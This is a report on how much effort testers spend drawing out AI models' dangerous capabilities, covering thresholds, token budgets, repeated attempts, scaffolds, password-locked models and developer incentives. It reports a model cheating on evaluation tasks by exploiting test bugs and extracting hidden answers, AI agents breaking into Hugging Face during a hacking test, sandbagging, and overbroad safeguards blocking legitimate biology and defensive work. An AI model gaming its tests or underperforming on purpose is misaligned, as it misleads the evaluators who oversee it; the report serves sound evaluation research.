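# How hard to push an AI model in a capability test: what developers, evaluators and regulators stand to gain

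## What a capability test is, and why the effort behind it matters

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help a person cause serious harm, or cause it by acting alone. Examples include helping a novice make a known biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers, the companies that train and release models, run these tests before release and sometimes during training. Outside evaluators run their own tests or review the developer's. If the result is high enough, the developer's own policy or a law requires it to add safeguards, delay the release or file a report.

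A model's score on a capability test depends on the testers as well as the model. A model that fails a hacking task when someone types in a bare question may pass it with a better prompt, access to a command line and twenty tries. Elicitation is everything testers do after training to bring out what a model can do, and elicitation effort is the time, money, skill and computing power they spend on it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares the gains to those from using five to twenty times as much training compute. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model properly and report different abilities.

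### From a harm to a release decision

Nobody can check directly whether a model would help someone release a pathogen, so testers use a substitute task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes four steps. Testers choose a measure of the harm. They build a task that resembles the harmful one or contains easier parts of it. They get the model to perform as well as it can on that task, then extrapolate from the result to the harm. In practice, the developer then compares the result with a capability threshold to decide whether, when and how to release the model.

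A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires safeguards, delay or a report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each area of risk. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place while still developing it.

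OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026, with cyberattack as the harm. A model meets the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes the testing that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious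 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts then set Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI declared the threshold met. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it limited the most advanced hacking abilities at first to a small group of testers.

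Comparing a model's capabilities with a threshold takes judgement, as does eliciting them. The threshold that Astra crossed is described in words, not set as a benchmark score. A perfect score did not settle whether Astra had crossed it, and OpenAI reached its conclusion by judging benchmarks and expert work together. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also leaves room for judgement. The company sets "alert thresholds", which should trip before a model reaches the dangerous level, and may base them on test results, expert assessments or other information.

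### How testers bring out a model's best performance

UK AISI and Redwood Research between them describe most of the techniques in use. In rough order of rising cost they are:

- Prompting: testers reword the request, or ask the model to plan and to split the task into parts.
- Tools: testers give the model a command line, a programming environment or the internet.
- Repeated attempts: the model tries many times and testers keep the best result; pass@k is the share of tasks on which it succeeds at least once in k attempts.
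- Scaffolds: testers wrap the model in software that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps, sometimes with several copies criticising one another.
- A version without refusals: the developer supplies a "helpful-only" model, which complies with dangerous requests, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for an inability.
- Further training: testers train the model on examples of the dangerous task itself, usually by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a narrow set of data.

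The order isn't strict. Thousands of repeated attempts at a long task can cost more than a simple scaffold. A version without refusals can be reused in many tests, while further training must be repeated for each ability. If the developer keeps a model's inner workings private, outsiders depend on the developer for both the version without refusals and the further training.

Testers sometimes leave out even simple techniques. In the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that a 2024 review of the policy's first year found that some of its tests had lacked basics such as keeping the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities was low, and it began to track such gaps.

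### Too little effort, and too much

Under-elicitation means testing a model with less effort than the people who could misuse or rely on it would make, which makes the score too low. Over-elicitation means testing with more effort than any realistic user could make, or scoring so generously that the result overstates what the model does in use. Both terms depend on which user or attacker the testers have in mind, so they are meaningful only once the testers have specified one.

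Developers often specify in their policies which actors they are concerned about. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns a "novice", anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while its Critical threshold concerns (among other things) what an expert could do with the model's help. Google DeepMind refers to actors with low to medium resources. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top programmes, and a footnote adds that the company means teams that "would be realistic for real-world threat actors". If an evaluator spends three months and a lot of money fine-tuning a model with the help of virologists, that is over-elicitation when the concern is a novice, but it may be about right when the concern is Anthropic's well-funded team.

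Generous scoring needs the same check. If a model breaks into a system on one attempt in a hundred, an attacker who can see at once which attempt worked will accept the other ninety-nine failures. A person following the model's instructions at a laboratory bench can't work that way, because each failure takes weeks and uses up materials, so pass@100 would overstate how much the model helps that person.

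Testers can push a model too hard when they measure misuse risk, because developers set misuse thresholds for realistic misuse. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, are sceptical of much that such tests promise, but they accept that for misuse evaluators need consider only what humans can draw out of a model, not its full potential. Some would reject the idea of over-elicitation on the grounds that a capability test is meant to find an upper limit, so more effort can only make the estimate more accurate. Redwood Research does define a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk, but its definition also ties that bound to a particular deployment setting. The bound can therefore be set for an attacker with a given budget, and a score that took ten times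 that budget does not show what that attacker could do.

For misuse the reply seems right, but it gives testers less reason to stop early than it first appears to, because it is hard to know what a realistic attacker can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the skills of state hackers are classified. Attackers also improve over time, since amateurs can use a good scaffold once somebody publishes it. Redwood suggests repeating the tests as methods advance, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's own servers. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak or the developer publishes them, attackers can remove the refusals and retrain the model themselves. A test on a helpful-only version, which might have looked excessive before, then becomes a realistic measure of the threat.

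The reply fails altogether for harm that a model might do on its own, because there is no human attacker to measure against. Barnett and Thiergart warn that such a model might use abilities its testers never found. Google DeepMind expects that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into testing for them, so it calls for conservative tests. For the ability to speed up AI research, though, it doubts that anyone will try harder than its own staff, and it may consider its own rate of progress as well as test scores.

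### Missed dangers and false alarms

A capability test can miss a dangerous ability the model has, or raise a false alarm about one it lacks. Under-elicitation makes missed dangers more likely, and over-elicitation makes false alarms more likely.

If a test misses a danger, the harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the test. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A later step may not catch the mistake. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release, because it should lack the abilities that the dangerous scenarios require. That judgment depends on whether the testers tried hard enough to find those abilities.

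A false alarm delays the developer and leads it to add safeguards that the model does not need. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In that breach, AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Safeguards affect users too. OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. On OpenAI's evidence, Astra was rated correctly, but users of a model wrongly placed at the same level would face the same disruption unnecessarily.

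The harms from false alarms and missed dangers also appear at different times. A false alarm affects the developer immediately by forcing it to postpone a launch. A missed danger may not become apparent for months, or ever if no one exploits the ability.

A test can show that a model has an ability more reliably than it can show that the model lacks one. A model that completes a task can do at least that much. When it fails, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may have been poor, or it might have succeeded with more attempts. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model, and they conclude that tests can establish the minimum a model can do but not the maximum. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but this report focuses on the people and institutions that do the testing.

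Redwood Research is less absolute, calling the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". For misuse, it suggests a fairly simple check, comparing the labour and skill of the testers with those of the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, and each is probably more skilled. If such a team finds nothing, that is decent evidence that lone terrorists would fail too, but much weaker evidence that a state would. If an afternoon of prompting finds nothing, that is weak evidence about almost anyone. Redwood's position is the more convincing one for misuse, provided that testers report the labour and skill they used, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a result came from a hundred contractors or an afternoon of prompting.

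A success is strong evidence that the model can do the task that stands in for the harm, but weaker evidence that it could cause the harm itself, because real targets differ from test ones. A high score may also reflect answers that were in the model's training data, and OpenAI built a second set of tasks for Astra because of this concern.

### Who tests, and under whose rules

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Outside evaluators include non-profits, such as METR, and companies, such as Goodfire. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce would work inside OpenAI to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Government institutes such as UK AISI test models for cyber, autonomy and criminal-misuse risks and inform ministers, but they don't license anything. Regulators enforce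 legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

Most capability thresholds still come from the developers' own safety policies. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such a policy at a time when Anthropic's stood at version 2.2. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The newest published versions from three leading developers in late 2026 are these:

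| Developer | Policy and version | Name for the threshold | What follows when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | High; Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Critical capability level, with a lower "tracked" level for some risks | For misuse, outside release only once the company judges the remaining risk acceptable; at the critical level, a written safety case as well |
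| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Capability or usage threshold | The company's own planned safeguards, and a stricter standard that it recommends to the whole industry |

OpenAI's entry may change, because Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. In September, though, OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing Critical threshold. Anthropic's entry differs from the other two because the company publishes regular risk reports, which set out its evidence and reasoning, instead of setting fixed triggers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the stricter standard alone while competitors go ahead without it, and cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research group that studies AI governance, welcomes the added transparency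 but observes that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself.

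## Estimate how far effort can move the score

A tester can see how much their choices affect a score by running the same model again with more effort, or by scoring its answers by a different rule. This gives a cleaner comparison than two organisations' scores for the same model, because their tasks, tools and versions of the model often differ too, and it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Several testers have published results from rerunning or rescoring a model this way. The score hardly moved in some cases and rose fivefold or more in others.

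### Gains measured in training compute

UK AISI's claim that elicitation can help as much as using five to twenty times the training compute almost certainly comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed published results on techniques for improving a finished model. The techniques had raised scores on tests with very different scales, so the review converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a better prompt raises the score of a model trained with compute C. If a model without that prompt would have needed a larger amount of compute, C′, to reach the higher score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the prompt helped as much on that test as training with five times the compute.

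In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) wrote 100 answers to each mathematical word problem, and a second model, trained to judge answers, picked the best. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had no judge. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Training the judge took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering each problem then took about 200 times as much compute as before. Asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests and needed no training.

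Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques gave more than 5 and some gave more than 20, so 20 is not the upper limit that UK AISI's wording suggests. Many of their figures are minimums, because they could often show only that a small model with the technique had beaten a larger one without it.

The figures may also be too high. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have much confidence in any single estimate. Researchers who invent a technique may report it on the tests where it helps most. A large gain can also mean only that extra training does little for that test. For one combination of further training and voting among many answers, their method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a set of maths problems, and Davidson and colleagues accept that some of these numbers look implausible. Developers now build much of what the review covered, such as following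 instructions and reasoning step by step, into their models before testers see them, so testers can't get those gains again. The review is good evidence that cheap work on a finished model can matter as much as a big increase in training, but it doesn't give a factor for correcting a score.

### What a larger token budget buys

Testers have since measured the effect of one kind of effort directly, by letting a model work for longer. Models read and write text in tokens, each about as long as a short word, and testers usually stop a run once the model has used a set number of them.

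In March 2026 UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, raised those limits well above the usual level. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. That is between four and five doublings, so each would add a little over five points. The next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the five after that another 100 million.

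The cost has been modest so far. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost UK AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. A well-funded developer may have good reasons to stop at 2 million tokens, but the cost of testing a single model is unlikely to be one of them.

The effect looks larger when testers express ability as a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) uses an 80% chance. For the best models on its hacking tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

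Longer tasks need more tokens, which explains much of this. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, UK AISI found that the fewest tokens used in a successful run rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those often matter most for judging danger. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, a simulated network that the model has to attack in 32 steps. No model that UK AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

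The token budget also affects forecasts. UK AISI had estimated that the horizon on its hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months when models had 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of a large budget. Someone who uses results from the smaller budget to predict when models will cross a threshold will predict too late a date.

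UK AISI set the low limit because, without it, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon. A fixed limit also let it compare one model with the next. The low limit is reasonable for tracking progress, although the steeper trend shows that it has a drawback even there. It would be a poor choice for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

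Hacking may be an unusually favourable case. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests from other fields, all with the same simple scaffold. The models could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up and could submit answers repeatedly. The table gives the average gain when the budget rose from the largest that published tests usually allow to the largest the researchers tried.

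| Test | Subject | Usual maximum, in tokens | Maximum tried | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
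| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Tokens matter in software too, but the two software tests showed small gains because published tests already allow generous budgets there. When UK AISI began with a lower budget and raised it from 1 million tokens to 10 million, performance on the same two tests rose by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet raising it several hundredfold brought almost no improvement. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. If that is right, a low token limit is a more serious flaw in a hacking test than in a test of medical or biological advice. The models differed widely on the first two tests in the table, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems.

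A tester can easily check whether a token limit is too low. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the limit from the score at the full limit, then divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) to get the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model solves 40% of the tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, its score is still rising by about ten points per tenfold increase. They treat a gain of less than one point per tenfold increase as nearly flat. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are minimums. A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, though, because the score might start rising again with a different scaffold.

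### What changes when a model gets several attempts

Testers can also let the model retry a task from the start. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the model fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 10% chance per attempt and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
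|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

A tester can thus raise a score from 10% to 65% without improving the model or the prompt. The higher figure is the right one only if two conditions hold, and they often fail.

A tester can't calculate pass@10, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in ten attempts, from the model's average score alone. Suppose a model averages 10% over a set of tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task and its attempts are independent, pass@10 is 65%. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, pass@10 is still 10%. Other mixes of success rates can give any result in between, so the tester has to run the ten attempts or know the success rate for each task.

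Attempts may also fail together for the same reason, such as a broken tool or misleading instructions. Within a single run, a model may repeat itself. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run once the model had given three answers in a row with the same meaning. When the model got no feedback, more than 90% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended that way. In a real attack, a failed break-in may also alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder.

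The other condition is that somebody can recognise a successful attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a user with ten answers and no way to tell them apart can only pick one, and is still right 10% of the time. An imperfect check helps less than one might expect. If it accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts it would accept 10 right answers and 9 wrong ones. A user who trusted it would be right slightly more than half the time.

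In experiments on Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25 points when the tester told it after each answer whether it was right, and 9 points when the tester did not. Even the 9 points overstate the gain, because the scoring gave credit for right answers that the model later abandoned. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. In a small trial, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some tests. Telling the model whether each attempt is right is realistic in programming or hacking, but much less so when someone wants expert advice on an open question.

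Ten attempts also cost more than one, unless the tester divides the same number of tokens among them. McFadyen and colleagues tested this split too, and ten short attempts beat one long attempt by 61% to 42% on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath the margin was only 65% to 63%, and three of the newer models did worse with the short attempts. A tester who wants the highest score therefore can't assume that more attempts are the best use of a fixed token budget.

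Google DeepMind's 2025 test of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much the scoring method can change the result in a safety report. The company used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a good human solution. According to Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, the company first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated the same model's score to allow for several attempts, which raised it almost fivefold to about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the new score as 0.73 and attributes the change to using METR's method.

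In the text of the updated card, Google still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. It also still ruled out that the model had reached either of the two thresholds for AI research, in one case explicitly because of the model's poor median result. A median result and a result over several attempts measure different things, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the result over several attempts seems more relevant to AI research. Stein-Perlman argues that people who use a model in real work can often try several times or easily pick the best of several outputs, which is plainly true of a task such as making a program run faster. A fair comparison with human experts would also count the cost of all the attempts.

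Counting several attempts can make sense even when a user couldn't pick out the successful one. Stein-Perlman quotes an earlier Anthropic rule under which a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved fairly easily to succeed far more often. Used this way, pass@10 is a forecast of what better elicitation would achieve, and reports should label it as one so that readers don't mistake it for the success rate of today's users.

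### Better scaffolds and further training

When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, a few days of work on the scaffold improved the model's performance substantially. METR would have reported a lower score if it had stopped a few days sooner. It reported that o1-preview had not done better than the best public model it had tested before. But many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR said it could not confidently set an upper bound on what the model could do.

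Researchers get around not knowing a model's best possible score by hiding an ability on purpose. They train a "password-locked" model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a password, and then try to recover the good performance without the password. Because they know how well the model does when unlocked, they can measure how far each technique falls short.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with two types of locked model. One type had an ordinary password lock, and the other had a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to do something it is meant not to do. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both types, but steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered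 the ability behind the tougher lock. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

This is probably because a prompt doesn't change the model. The tester has to find wording that triggers the good behaviour, and for a locked model, little besides the password may work. A multiple-choice question needs only one correct letter, but a working program needs a long series of correct steps, and the lock can spoil any of them. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can weaken whatever holds the ability back.

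Fine-tuning might teach the model something new, in which case the test would no longer measure what the model could already do. An earlier study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), partly addresses this concern. It found that a few good examples were often enough to restore the locked abilities, even when all the examples came from one narrow subject. Those examples are very unlikely to have taught the model the other subjects. When testers had no good examples but could grade the model's answers, they could often restore the abilities by rewarding good answers, though less reliably.

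These locks are deliberate, and an ordinary model may fail for different reasons, such as losing track of a long task. Testers therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how much ability an ordinary model has beyond what tests measure. The experiments do show that even a thorough search for prompts can miss an ability the model has, particularly on long tasks.

### One model with three time horizons

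The widest spread in scores came from the scoring rule alone. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. To estimate a time horizon, METR records how long people take on each task and how often the model succeeds. It then fits a curve that shows the model's chance of success falling as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half.

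Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score such attempts.

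| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The last figure is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The usual rule gives the narrowest interval and has the advantage that METR chose it before seeing Sol's results. But it assumes that the model could not have done any of the tasks it cheated on without cheating, and nobody knows whether that is true. METR also believes that the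 wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced different figures.

How to score cheating depends partly on which harm the test is meant to assess. A model that breaks into its own test has demonstrated some of the skills needed for hacking. But if the concern is that a model could do AI research by itself, a stolen answer shows very little about whether it could have found the answer without cheating. A time horizon for software work is closer to the second case, which favours the lower figures but doesn't show that 11.3 hours is accurate.

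Because its own measurement had failed, METR based its judgement on further benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-run trend in AI abilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and it did not believe that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well be correct, but it meant that an outside evaluator was relying partly on the developer's numbers and on the assumption that the new model had not departed from the trend.

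## Work out what the developer gains from a low or a high score

Developers run many capability tests themselves, so they decide how much effort goes into them. A low score on a dangerous-capability test lets a developer avoid delay and the cost of safeguards, while a high score on a test of useful skills helps it win customers and investors. It therefore has a reason to push a model hard when testing useful skills and to stop early when testing for danger. The two kinds of test overlap a good deal, because a model that can find flaws in software is both more useful and more dangerous. The evidence that developers act on these incentives is mixed, and critics also accuse some of them of exaggerating how dangerous their models are.

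### Two audiences for one model

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser ones and is available to approved organisations. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which is addressed to buyers, Anthropic says the model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

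Anthropic also published a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on research problems. Anthropic found that the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" and had a poor sense of which ideas were new.

Both descriptions can be true. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but there is no comparable check for a research plan in biology. The conditions also differed. The announcement lists the model's best achievements, whereas the teams in the exercise had 16 hours and ran into significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these problems to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's own ability. An attacker with several months could probably work around many of them.

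The clearest evidence of a double standard would be one company running the same task on the same model twice, with more effort for buyers than for the safety report. The published cases are looser than that. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* collects several in which a developer's danger test looks weak:

- Anthropic scored 0.21 with its Sonnet 3.6 model on some of the RE-Bench research tasks, where METR had scored 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic said that the two scores were not directly comparable.
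- When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
- Anthropic dropped its earlier ten-try rule for AI research tasks and gave the model one attempt.

All three choices lowered the score on a danger test. Stein-Perlman admits he picked the worst examples, so they show that such testing happens but not how common it is. He also thinks Meta's model was not dangerous. Careless work would produce the same pattern as self-interest, and people outside the companies cannot easily tell which was the cause.

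Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, suggests the opposite. According to the model's system card, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several versions, including one without refusals. Staff studied the failures, rewrote the prompts and reported the highest score any version achieved on each test, much as a company trying to impress buyers would.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that experts tested an earlier version that did not refuse requests, and found optimistic plans, guessed doses and errors of scale. Anthropic accepts that these faults may be more pronounced in that version than in the finished model. It still counted poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch among its reasons for judging that the model fell short of the higher biology threshold. Testing a version that does not refuse prevents refusals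 from hiding what the model can do, but that version's faults may have led Anthropic to underestimate the finished model.

### A simple model of the developer's choice

A small calculation shows when a developer gains from testing harder. It is an illustration with invented figures.

Suppose a model really does have a dangerous ability, and the developer's tests find it with probability p. If they find it, the developer pays K for safeguards and delay. If they miss it, the model causes harm H, and the developer bears a share s of that harm through lost business and damage to its own operations. With probability d, somebody also establishes that the developer should have found the danger, and the developer then pays F in fines, compensation and lost trust. Its expected cost is

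pK + (1 − p)(sH + dF) + the cost of testing.

Raising p makes the developer more likely to pay K and less likely to pay sH + dF. More effort therefore pays only if

sH + dF > K + c,

where c is the marginal cost of raising the chance of detection, meaning the extra spending on tests divided by the increase in p. Let K be $200 million, H $10 billion, s 1% and F $500 million.

| Chance of being caught, d | Share of harm, sH | Expected penalty, dF | Total | Compared with K = $200m |
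|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100m | $50m | $150m | The developer gains from stopping early |
| 20% | $100m | $100m | $200m | Break-even, before the cost of testing |
| 30% | $100m | $150m | $250m | The developer gains from pushing on |

The cost of testing has little effect on this result. If another $1 million of work raises the chance of detection by five percentage points, c is $20 million, which moves the break-even point from 20% to 24%. The main cause is that the developer bears so little of the harm. For society, avoiding $10 billion of harm is worth fifty times what the safeguards cost, but at d = 10% the developer still does better by not finding out.

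Some of the simplifications make the developer's incentive to put in more effort look stronger than it is. The calculation assumes that a missed danger always leads to harm. If it does so only one time in ten, the expected harm falls to $1 billion and the developer's share to $10 million, and d has to reach 38% before more effort pays. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, so its share of the worst disasters may be smaller than its share of moderate ones. Other simplifications make the incentive look weaker than it is. Staff may care about harm to strangers, and if the developer gives that harm one more percentage point of weight, sH alone equals K.

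K also varies from model to model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned these safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some users were affected much more. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Improvements like this reduce the cost of crossing a threshold, which makes it less tempting to test lightly.

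A delay hurts a developer more if the developer releases models often. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so a month's delay would have used up a large part of each version's time as the newest model.

Once a developer has built safeguards for one model, applying them to the next costs much less. The developer then has little reason to hide a dangerous ability, but also less reason to look for one. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant safeguards are already in place. For models that don't advance the frontier, it may also skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. This is a sensible way to save money if the safeguards work, but if they fail, nobody will know how much the model could have helped an attacker.

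### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the tests were less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless.

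The payoff model predicts such cuts when competition means a developer loses more by delaying. But the reports rest on anonymous accounts, and calendar days are a rough measure of effort. Testers can run thousands of automated attempts in parallel, so they may get more done in a week now than they once did in a month. They can't speed up experiments with human volunteers in the same way, so those are the most likely to suffer from a short deadline.

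Testing time has not shrunk steadily since then. METR (2026) dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, although its evaluation covered only the model's ability to do AI research. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested the model's hacking abilities. Neither case shows how long a typical model gets, but both suggest that a developer will find more time when it already suspects a model is dangerous, which doesn't help with a danger it doesn't suspect.

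### Thresholds that move

A developer can avoid K by changing the threshold instead of the score. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns helping people with a basic technical background make known weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do far more damage.

In early 2026 a model reached the higher threshold if it could "significantly help" a team, such as one with moderate resources and expert backing. Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card that, on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already did this because they made such teams more productive in general. The company thought this reading missed the real risk, so it judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold and said it would probably revise the wording.

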